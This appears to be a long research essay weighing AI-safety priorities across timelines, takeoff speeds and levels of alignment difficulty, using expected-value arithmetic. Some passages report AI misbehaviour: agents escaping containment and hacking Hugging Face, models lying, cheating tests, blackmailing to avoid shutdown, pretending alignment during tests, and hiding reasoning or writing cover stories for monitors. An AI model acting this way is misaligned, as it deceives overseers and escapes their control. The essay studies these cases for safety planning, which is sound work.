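So far the probabilities have been fixed, as if no action could affect when AI arrives or how fast it improves. For some actions that is wrong. The overall chance of a good outcome in the table is 65%, which comes from multiplying each scenario's probability p by its chance of success S and adding the results. An action can change either factor, and for small changes:

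change in overall success = sum of (p × change in S) + sum of (S × change in p)

Impact weighting covers only the first sum. Suppose a treaty would delay AI enough to move five percentage points of probability from the early scenario to the middle one, without making either safer. The overall chance of success would rise from 65% to 66.5%, the same gain as if researchers cut the risk in the early scenario from 60% to 55%. But a planner who assesses the scenarios one at a time will find no benefit from the treaty in any of them, because assuming that AI arrives early means assuming that the treaty has already failed to prevent it.

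This matters for Ladish's 30 years, most of which would exist only because people had worked to gain that time. Ladish concluded that this work was urgent. A researcher who takes the 30 years as given and begins a slow programme of theory is relying on others to do it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord described the general problem in 2014, using the example of takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They thought a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades, would probably be safer. Researchers would have a better idea of what kind of system they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable. Wider society would also see the danger coming, and might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before.

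They concluded that technical researchers could reasonably assume a fast takeoff, over days, weeks or months, because so little other work would get done in that case. They also concluded that people choosing an overall strategy should not assume one, because their choices could affect how fast the takeoff is.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Safety researchers had argued against it because such a system would be hard to understand and control. But if a system is hard to understand, it may also have difficulty improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that neuromorphic designs might be preferable.

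Some invented numbers show how this could be right. Suppose a more transparent design has a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, and humanity survives 30% of fast takeoffs and 80% of slow ones. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 55%. Suppose the neuromorphic design is more dangerous at either speed, with survival rates of 20% and 75%, but has only a 20% chance of a fast takeoff. The overall chance of survival is then 64%. Planners who considered only fast takeoffs, or only slow ones, would reject the neuromorphic design even though it is safer overall.

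The second sum can also be negative. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI, in order to prepare for it, could encourage people to build it. A reader of Ord's *Broad Timelines* similarly complained that Anthropic and other companies argue that powerful AI could come soon and that they should therefore be at the forefront to make it safe, and then push the forefront forward. Whether or not this is fair to the companies, we can count the full leverage of their safety work in the early scenario only if we also subtract any harm from making that scenario more likely.

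### When the stakes differ

In an example from Forethought's note, the stakes differ modestly between timelines. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover and AI research was fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Taylor's scores were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. They scored 2027 below 2035 mainly because they expected a greater risk that a handful of people would seize power, and 2045 below 2035 mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence.

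MacAskill's scores are several times lower than Taylor's, but only the ratios between dates affect the planning weights. If the two sets of scores are applied to early, middle and late AI in the table, the shares change from 37%, 54% and 9% to:

- 33%, 62% and 5% with Taylor's scores;
- 29%, 64% and 7% with MacAskill's.

The adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Taylor and MacAskill said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the early date first.

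Stakes would matter far more if some outcomes were thousands of times worse than others. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* examines this possibility for people who mainly want to reduce future suffering. In one version of what it calls the extreme outcome dominance hypothesis, the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of all expected suffering. The same question applies to good outcomes.

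How to combine probability and leverage depends on how widely the outcomes are spread. The essay suggests treating the amount of suffering as a product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what values they hold. Multiplying many independent factors produces a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that bell curve, σ, is 1, the worst 1% of outcomes contribute 9% of the expected suffering. They contribute 37% if σ is 2 and 75% if σ is 3. Their share passes one half when σ is about 2.3, where each standard deviation multiplies the suffering by about ten.

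Some evidence supports spreads that wide. Deaths in wars follow a distribution with a very long tail, so a few wars account for a large part of the total. Most futures probably contain very little suffering compared with what is physically possible, which leaves room for a few that are far worse. People have also described specific ways extreme suffering could happen, such as powerful agents carrying out threats against each other.

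According to the essay, however, it is very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on that scale, and futures probably don't vary more than wars or crimes do. Murder is far worse than petty theft, but police forces don't spend their whole budget on murder. Suffering today doesn't clearly have one dominant source either, since industrial fishing and insect farming may rival factory farming. The essay concludes in favour of giving a significant share of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

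The essay concedes that extreme outcomes are more likely to dominate if one counts the suffering that eventually occurs. But this is partly because nobody knows how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation, and those unknowns help little in choosing a project. The essay therefore averages over them and compares possible states of civilisation.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it settles only one of the three factors in the planning weight. A scenario may contain so much suffering because little can be done to prevent it. If one scenario is a thousand times worse than another and equally likely, but effort has a thousandth of the leverage in the worse one, the two have the same weight. The worst 1% of outcomes also includes disasters that nobody has thought of. Preparing for one catastrophe covers only part of that 1%, and a measure that helps a little against many catastrophes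 may be worth more.

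## Should research assume that alignment is easy, moderately hard or very hard?

A planner can weight levels of difficulty the same way as dates. Three well-known arguments differ on where researchers should aim. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected in 2023 that its research would matter most if alignment is moderately hard. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wants people to work on scenarios where ordinary engineering fails. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, argued in 2016 for working on AI made with known techniques, partly because researchers could start immediately.

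### Three levels of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that because even the near-term behaviour of AI systems is hard to predict, alignment could be anything from very easy to impossible. It divides this range into three parts and assigns different work to each.

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | Work for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms, help policymakers with structural risks |
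| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them |
| Pessimistic | The problem is essentially unsolvable | Collect evidence that safety methods will not work, and sound the alarm |

The existing methods were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating itself using written principles. In the optimistic case, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does. In the pessimistic case, technical research can hardly reduce the risk. Anthropic concluded that safety research would probably have an "outsized impact" in the intermediate scenarios, and it wanted a portfolio of projects that would do the most good there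 and still help somewhat in the others.

This argument restates the success curve in words. Part of its conclusion is true by definition, because an intermediate scenario is one where enough focused work succeeds. The essay also gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell how much weight the intermediate scenarios deserve.

Some invented numbers show what is at issue. Leverage is again proportional to P(1 − P), as on the logistic curve.

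| | Easy | Moderately hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk of disaster if companies are careful | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Share of planning weight | 12% | 84% | 4% |
| Risk of disaster if companies rush the easy case | 15% | 50% | 99% |
| Share of planning weight | 47% | 51% | 2% |

If companies are careful, moderately hard alignment gets 84% of the weight, even though it is the least likely of the three levels. But this depends on the assumption that the risk is 2% if alignment is easy. If companies in a race would skip known precautions, raising that risk to 15%, easy alignment deserves almost as much weight as moderately hard alignment. If haste also raised the risk under moderately hard alignment to 75%, easy alignment would get the most weight, at 54%.

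### Does easy alignment take care of itself?

Some of the people who are most hopeful about alignment still think that safety work matters. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but that people still have to do the work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". Greenblatt thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. If that is right, a great deal depends on effort even if there is no deep obstacle to alignment.

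Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, is less worried about this case. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers a world where companies only have to train away bad behaviour that tests can detect. He writes that they could still fail, and that this would be particularly embarrassing, but he does not expect it.

Events in 2026 give some reason to expect more trouble than that. OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that the agents had followed a rule against manipulating people but had taken other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

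Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and reward. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that the company had evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Engineers can find and repair a flawed environment if they have time to look. One would expect such flaws if alignment were fairly easy and companies were in a hurry, although they could occur at any level of difficulty.

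Easy alignment also brings a danger, because the simple interventions that make a model behave well can make it behave badly too. Leike thinks it would be pretty easy to produce an evil version of Claude that is just as capable. So for someone who expects alignment to be easy, inventing new alignment methods is probably less useful than checking whether companies apply the methods they have and keeping malicious users from retraining the models.

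### The worlds where trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues as follows:

1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it.
2. If this loop works for alignment, humanity probably survives.
3. The worlds in which AI kills us are therefore mostly worlds in which the loop fails.
4. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore focus on those worlds.

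The loop could fail because AI abilities jump so suddenly that the first design has to be right, or because a system behaves well to deceive its makers. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures are more robust. For example, a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages will soon have software that fails silently. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same fault because it rewards whatever looks good to the human rater, including outputs with problems the rater has missed.

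People may also not know what to look for. For example, someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator, get one that works, and publish the plans without considering whether it can be turned into a bomb. With leaded petrol, no short laboratory test could have revealed the harm, which took decades of large-scale use to appear.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Like conditioning on disaster, this inference leaves out how much of the risk anyone can remove. Suppose the loop has a 70% chance of working, which leaves a 5% risk of disaster, and a 30% chance of failing, which leaves a 70% risk. Failed loops then account for 86% of the total risk. But a project that removes a tenth of the risk where the loop works cuts the total risk by 0.35 percentage points, while one that removes a hundredth of the risk where it fails cuts it by only 0.21. Wentworth's worlds, where the loop fails, are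 the better target if the share of risk that work can remove there is more than a sixth of the share it can remove where the loop works. That may well be true, but it needs an argument about tractability.

Whether the loop of finding and fixing problems works can also depend on how developers use it. One of the failures Wentworth considers most likely is that a company sees problems in advance and trains them away without addressing the cause, leaving problems that are harder to notice. A slower company might have kept the loop working. More time and better incentives may be the remedy for that failure, and they are also what is needed if alignment is easy but developers are rushed.

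How well trial and error works is also a matter of degree. Feedback can be slow or partial, and researchers can sometimes recast a problem to get more of it. Hubinger recommends building "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned in a known way. Because researchers know the flaw, they can test whether a method finds or removes it. This research is aimed at Wentworth's worlds, where trial and error fails, but if its lessons carry over to real systems, it would make trial and error work better there.

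His complaint about RLHF raises a harder problem for any portfolio, since a method could help at one level of difficulty and do harm at another. Anthropic defends RLHF as the foundation for later safety methods, including Constitutional AI. Both views could be right. Suppose a training method cuts the risk by two percentage points if alignment is easy, has no effect if it is moderately hard, and adds three points if it is very hard, because the method hides the remaining problems. The method is then worth using only if easy alignment is more than 1.5 times as likely as very hard alignment.

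OpenAI has tried to avoid this trade-off in one respect. According to Pachocki, it rewards models for the results of their written reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. A model then has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the text, so researchers can keep checking it for signs of trouble.

### AI made with known methods

Christiano called AI "prosaic" if it can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. In 2016 he put the chance that someone would build it at more than 10%. Nobody knew how to align such a system, and he thought building it would not necessarily make the problem more approachable. Researchers could therefore do nearly as well by starting at once as by waiting until it existed. He concluded that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

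He answered the worry about unknown details by putting a limit on how much knowing them could help. Suppose an alignment method depends completely on some design choice, and the most likely option has a 25% probability. Someone who works on that option will have the right one a quarter of the time, so knowing the answer in advance could make the work at most four times as productive (1 divided by the probability of the most likely option).

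This argument does not depend on how hard alignment is. If aligning prosaic AI is easy, researchers should find at least a candidate solution quickly and can then move on. If it is infeasible, Christiano thought people needed to know early. Companies could not catch up on safety after building the system, so everyone would have to rely on coordination. He also warned against being confident that it is infeasible, since that means ruling out every method anyone might think of.

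Christiano's bet on the kind of AI that would be built has held up well. Pachocki describes today's systems as mainly the product of repeating a simple optimisation step with enormous computing power, and regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. Christiano's claim that building AI would teach researchers little about aligning it has held up less well. Pachocki says that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI. His examples are RLHF and the monitoring of written reasoning, which was impossible before models reasoned in writing. In 2023 Anthropic similarly held that some safety methods can only work on large models.

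This weakens the case for starting early on everything, but not for studying the systems that companies are making. It also shows that being able to work on a problem now is not enough reason to prioritize it. A problem may be easy to start on because it involves systems like today's, while the decisive problems appear only in more capable ones.

### Can anyone make progress if alignment is very hard?

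Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic writers in the field, thinks alignment is possible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work. On this view, the ideas are missing and there is too little time to find them. One more researcher-year would therefore add little, but a campaign that gained decades for research could add a great deal.

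Other people use "hard" to mean something much less hopeless. Hubinger uses a scale drawn by his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger thinks alignment could very well be as hard as Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close. Apollo took enormous effort but succeeded, so a problem that hard would belong among Anthropic's intermediate scenarios. Hubinger's "hard worlds" are therefore mostly worlds where research has high leverage.

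Besides model organisms, Hubinger wants better interpretability, which means examining a neural network's internals to work out what it is computing. A more capable model can pretend more convincingly during a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should get better at not thinking about the fact that it is pretending. He also wants methods for supervising a model when no human can tell whether its answer is right, and training procedures that researchers have tested thoroughly enough beforehand to trust them to work the first time.

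Much of this research would be useful at more than one level of difficulty. Interpretability could reveal ordinary faults if alignment is easy, help prevent disaster if it is moderately hard, and provide evidence for stopping AI development if it is hopeless. Training data that stops a chatbot from blackmailing people has a narrower direct use, because engineers must be able to recognise blackmail to write such data.

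But fixing today's models could help with the harder problem indirectly. Leike argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. People could still understand what such a model was doing, because alignment research is their own field. If human researchers could eventually solve the very hard problem, so could this model, and people would only have to solve the moderately hard problem of building one they can trust.

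Hubinger supports this plan but does not think it lets people put off the hard parts. Aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of them, and in a race there may not be time to do everything at the end. A reader of Leike's post objected that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all make the same subtle error. Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear measure of success, and that automated alignment research is such a task. He hopes to get around this by separating out parts of the research that people can measure.

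### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

Both Anthropic researchers have become more optimistic about some things. At the start of 2024, Hubinger saw three ways in which training could produce catastrophic misalignment. He gave a 5–10% chance that learning to predict text would do it alone, and 10–15% that reinforcement learning would bring out a misaligned personality the model had picked up from its training text. He gave 20–25% to long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as running a business profitably over time. Such training could favour systems that seek power and pretend to be aligned. By November 2025 he had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%. He still considered long-horizon training the most worrying, and thought that companies had not yet done enough of it to find out whether it produces such systems.

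Leike changed his mind further. In early 2025 he wrote an internal memo about his worries, because several models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had lied or cheated on tests. By January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. His main evidence came from automated auditing, in which one AI tempts a model to misbehave and another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. A modest amount of extra training had reduced the rate of "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, to almost zero.

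The models might just have learned to recognise tests. Anthropic looked into this for Claude Opus 4.5 and removed a dataset that was making the model more aware of being tested. The final model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned, which is some evidence that the improvement was real. But Leike says all of this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Hubinger says much the same, so the two disagree less about the evidence than about what will happen when people can no longer understand those outputs.

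By September 2026 the news was mixed. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though he gave no figures. He also wrote that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, because the models had become better at manipulating it and could do more without writing anything down. Their reasoning was also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. In March the computer scientist Boaz Barak had similarly written in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models were better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

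Good test results can make both the easy case and the very hard case more likely. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that a model passing even very hard tests could indicate a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic, in which the model is only pretending to be aligned. Suppose, starting from the earlier probabilities of 45% for easy, 25% for moderately hard and 30% for very hard, that a model has a 95% chance of doing well on tests if alignment is easy, 60% if it is moderately hard, and 90% if it is very hard, because a deceptive model would hide its faults. Good results then raise the probability of the easy case to 50% and of the very hard case to 32%, and lower that of the moderately hard case, where technical work has the most leverage, to 18%. A test that a deceptive model would fail would solve this problem, which is another reason to value interpretability.

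In November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. It drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a cover story for whoever was monitoring them.

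If this is accurate, alignment is getting harder, and existing methods are much less likely to be sufficient already. But it is weak evidence on whether alignment is moderately hard or very hard. Some of the insiders believed the problem is fixable, while others believed companies should stop training new models. Mills does not say what share of the staff holds either view or give any test results, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Trouble containing a model also partly reflects its capability, since a model that is better at hacking is harder to confine, whatever its goals.

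Many of the public statements by the companies' own scientists are about speed. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In November he proposed that labs adopt common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), citing "our uncertainties about alignment". These statements could mean that alignment is very hard or that researchers have too little time to solve it.

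Technical researchers should probably assume that alignment is moderately hard, and that they will soon be unable to check a model by reading what it writes. This assumption favours interpretability, model organisms and new methods of supervision over more training against obvious faults. It would be a poor assumption for someone who could help to slow the race between AI companies. Extra time would be useful even if alignment is easy, because companies in a hurry may not use the methods they already have.

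## Does early AI deserve more effort than its probability suggests?

If AI arrives early, people will have done less safety work beforehand, so each extra year of work could count for more. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised technical researchers in 2014 to focus on fast-takeoff scenarios, which would leave little time for anyone else's work. They saw this research as a hedge, which makes sense even for people who hope for a slow takeoff.

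If returns to safety work are logarithmic, the argument for giving early AI extra effort is strong. Suppose a slow takeoff would bring a hundred times as much safety work in total. An extra researcher-year would then be worth only a hundredth as much in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, so a researcher should focus on the fast one even if it has only a 2% chance of happening. Early work also has the advantage that later researchers can build on it, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the quantity of late work to matter more.

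### Two models from 2015

A year later, Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to dates. He counted roughly human-level AI as "soon" if it came within 20 years, which meant before 2035, and as "later" if it came in the 50 years after that. His first model compares the value, v, of a little extra work on the soon problem (S) and on the later problem (L):

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

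Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to the problem in its final form, and r is all the work, past and future, that the problem will have received by its deadline. The ratio for r is inverted because an extra unit of work is worth 1/r.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. The last row of the table belongs to the second model.

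| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early and later AI | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done up to 2015 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI. Early AI had about 18% of the probability in this comparison but 77% of the planning weight.

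The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. The second assumes a strong effect. The total work on each problem grows exponentially, and someone who raises that total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so later AI loses nothing by being a more crowded field. What matters is how large the extra work is compared with the work already done, h:

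v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)] = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

In this model, work on later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. He also concluded that people working on later AI should try hard to attract others to the problem, because most of the value of their work comes from doing so.

Only eight people estimated the probability ratio, after a discussion, and only five estimated each of the other ratios, without a discussion. In the first model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Perhaps nobody gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude,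 so an unusually good project on one problem would often beat a typical project on the other.

The estimate of 10 for total work can also mislead, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, because the value of extra work depends on the average of 1/r, not the average of r. Suppose later AI is equally likely to receive 2 or 38 times as much work as early AI. The average of r is 20, but the average of 1/r is about 0.26, so extra work on early AI is worth only about 3.8 times as much as extra work on later AI. Someone who is very unsure how much attention later AI will get should therefore use a smaller multiplier than their average forecast suggests.

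Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect early AI partly because they hate looking silly. A 1% chance of early AI might be the right estimate, but in most of the other 99% of cases, people will look back and think the chance was practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste in hindsight.

### The same calculation today

Eight years of Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period remain, and forecasters now disagree about whether AI before 2035 is unlikely or almost certain. The table keeps his other two medians, 1.5 and 10, and changes only the probabilities. The new probabilities are rough guesses for illustration, not published forecasts.

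| A view close to that of | AI before 2035 | AI from 2035 to 2085 | Probability ratio | First model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Ord | 40% | 40% | 1 | 15 |
| The AI Futures Project | 80% | 15% | 5.3 | 80 |

Someone who agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, whose median year is 2047, is in nearly the same position as the Oxford researchers were in 2015. Lifland and colleagues are in a very different position because they think AI may well beat top experts before 2028. Cotton-Barratt built his model to check whether people were neglecting a tail scenario, but Lifland and colleagues now treat that scenario as the central case. They hardly need the multiplier, because they consider early AI likely enough to dominate their plans without it.

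Their real choice is between dates within the next decade or so, such as AI before 2029 and AI around 2036. That requires a new estimate of how much more work the later date would allow. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, where much of the safety field began, has grown by 10–25% a year. If annual safety work has grown at that rate and continues to, the total by the end of 2036 will be between two and six times the total by the end of 2028. With Cotton-Barratt's relevance ratio of 1.5, AI before 2029 has roughly three to nine times the leverage of AI around 2036.

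A planner who sees a 25% chance of AI before 2029, and treats any later arrival as if it came in 2036, should therefore give the early scenario 52% to 75% of the weight. With a 3% chance, the early scenario gets 9% to 22%. The gap in leverage could also be wider than these growth rates imply. Forethought expects that if AI comes later, takeoff will be slower and researchers will have more time to use human-level AI systems for safety work.

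However, extra work can become less valuable if time is too short. In Cotton-Barratt's model, halving the total work always doubles the value of an extra year of work. But on the k = 2 success curve, that value peaks and then falls as the total shrinks. If a problem that needs 10,000 researcher-years for even odds gets only 1,000, an extra year is worth less than half as much as it would be at 10,000, because so little work is getting done that one more year is unlikely to matter.

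Mowshowitz wrote in November that he had not seen a plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If no such plan exists, technical research aimed at 2027 may have low leverage, even though almost nobody has time to do it. Work on delaying superintelligence could still have high leverage.

### Who else will do the work?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that how much work others will do depends on takeoff speed as well as on when advanced AI arrives. In a fast takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it already does, so people who worry about catastrophe do most of the alignment research. They can pick a technical problem and try to solve it.

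In a slow takeoff, AI becomes a big part of the economy before it becomes dangerous, and many alignment problems show up while the systems are still weak. Companies then work on these problems for their own reasons. A researcher who worries about catastrophe has to predict what the companies will do anyway and look for what they will leave out.

Shlegeris gave the example of debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He had come to expect companies to use simple versions of such methods by default, since a company that already has a question-answering model will use it to help check the next one. Someone who spends a year on the simple version may therefore add little that companies wouldn't have done anyway, even if AI arrives soon. Developing the method as far as it can go might be a better use of the year, because Shlegeris was less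 sure that companies would do that.

Companies also fix only the problems they notice. If Wentworth is right that training on human ratings hides problems, customers will not complain about them, and a slow takeoff will not bring much work on them. New researchers may also arrive too late. If a takeoff lasts three years and the necessary research takes four, somebody has to start the research before the takeoff begins, however many people join later.

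Scenarios where AI arrives very late could be as neglected as those where it arrives very early. If progress stalled for decades, people might lose interest in AI and dismiss those who had warned about it. The scenarios in between would then get the most safety work.

### Is the near future easier to influence?

In November 2020, as his own timelines were getting shorter, Kokotajlo asked *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He suggested that safety work might be more neglected if timelines are short, and asked for other considerations.

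In the discussion, Kokotajlo said that he had a good idea of which projects would build transformative AI if it came soon, and that some people who cared about safety already worked there. He guessed that if it came within seven years, there was a 40% chance that OpenAI would build it, 20% that DeepMind would and 40% that someone else would. Later AI might come from a government or from Asia, where he had far fewer contacts.

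Six years later, OpenAI and DeepMind are still among the leaders, but so is Anthropic, which did not exist in 2020. A safety researcher who made contacts at the first two companies in 2020 chose well but missed one of the three most important places. Prediction is even harder over longer periods. Language models now use the transformer, a design researchers introduced in 2017, so nobody who was preparing in 2015 for AI to arrive soon could have studied it.

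A 2026 post in the newsletter Multiplier argues that people who expect AI soon can aim their work more precisely, because they probably know which countries, companies, techniques and political leaders will be involved. People working on later AI have to guess at a situation that could be very different from the present.

But better predictions about who will matter add most to the influence of people who already have access to the decisions. An employee at a leading AI company may be able to change a safety test next month. A student may know just as well which company will matter in 2028 but have no way to affect what it does.

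### Is most of the danger in early scenarios?

In *What timelines to act on* (2026), the researcher Oscar Delaney lists four reasons to favour shorter timelines, including neglectedness, predictability and what he calls firefighting. The firefighting argument is that if disaster is unlikely overall, much of the risk probably comes from AI arriving unusually early. Half the risk might then come from the earliest fifth of someone's timelines.

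This requires the earliest fifth to be, on average, four times as risky as the rest. Whether that justifies extra effort depends on how high the risks are. The table compares two cases, again assuming that leverage is proportional to P(1 − P).

| | Low risk overall | High risk overall |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the earliest fifth | 20% | 80% |
| Risk in the other four fifths | 5% | 20% |
| Share of disasters in the earliest fifth | 50% | 50% |
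| Planning weight of the earliest fifth | 46% | 20% |

Firefighting is nearly the right rule in the low-risk case. In the high-risk case, early AI deserves no more weight than its probability suggests, because an 80% risk is as hard to change as a 20% risk. The firefighting argument is therefore stronger for someone who thinks disaster is unlikely than for someone who expects it, as Delaney's condition implies.

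There are good reasons to think early AI is riskier. Forethought expects a faster takeoff if AI comes early, which would give people less time to react. A faster takeoff would also weaken one of the most practical safeguards, using weaker but trusted models to monitor and restrain stronger ones, because the stronger models could quickly become too capable for this to work.

The best counterargument Forethought found is that today's AI may be unusually safe. Current models learn from human text and so come to understand human values, which makes them easier to train to act on those values. A system that learned only by winning strategy games might be much harder to align. Early AI would probably resemble today's models, while later AI might not. Forethought still thought the overall risk was probably lower if AI came later.

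When risk is higher, there is also more of it to remove, but Forethought valued preventing a takeover about 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than if it is automated in 2027. A researcher would therefore need to cut the risk by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 scenario, before allowing for how likely each scenario is. Forethought found it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately would reduce risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario.

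### Start with early AI and switch later?

Delaney's fourth reason is that people who prepare for early AI can usually switch to preparing for later AI if progress turns out to be slow. Someone who prepares for 2040 and finds that AI is arriving in 2028 has no time to start again.

Suppose a hundred researchers think AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 5 years and an 80% chance of arriving in 15. They have 500 researcher-years before the early date and another 1,000 between the two dates. If returns are logarithmic and work on one scenario doesn't help with the other, the best plan divides all 1,500 researcher-years in proportion to the probabilities, with 300 for early AI and 1,200 for later AI. But the work on early AI has to happen in the first five years, so it takes 300 of the first 500 researcher-years, or 60% of the effort in that period, even though early AI has only a 20% probability.

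If the field then doubles in size, the total will be 2,500 researcher-years. The plan would give early AI 500 of them, which is all the work the researchers can do before the early date. So they should all start with early AI, even though they think it probably won't happen.

This result depends on whether work for later scenarios can wait. Forethought warns that people can't postpone all of it without some loss, and Delaney gives the example of building a community, which takes years and can't be rushed at the end. If some of the work for the 15-year scenario has to begin now, a few of the hundred researchers should do it. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback in case they don't.

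Starting with early AI sacrifices less when the work will also be useful later. A method for supervising today's models may still be useful in 2036, and Forethought notes that researchers who work together on early AI could later move to other problems. Outreach to high-school students, by contrast, is of little use if the decisive systems arrive in 2028. Work on early AI may not carry over if a new kind of AI replaces language models, and the methods fitted most closely to today's systems would then help least.

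### How far toward early AI?

Delaney also gives reasons to plan for later AI: many people in the field are still junior, some work needs a long time, and American politics may become more receptive to regulation. Very pessimistic people may see their best chance in later scenarios, and those who care most about an excellent future may think that achieving one needs more preparation. He finds the case for early AI a bit stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines.

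The size of this shift depends on how widely the forecast is spread. In Kokotajlo's March distribution, the 30th percentile was around the start of 2029, a year or so before the median of 2030. For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the 30th percentile was about 2041 and the median was 2050, assuming AI arrives this century.

The suggestion also implies how much more leverage early scenarios have. If the planning date is the midpoint of the planning weights, the earliest 30% of the probability must carry as much weight as the other 70%, so early scenarios must have on average 70/30, or about 2.3, times the leverage of later ones. Cotton-Barratt's medians for relevance and total work multiply to 15, which would put the midpoint at about the 6th percentile if the boundary between early and later AI fell there.

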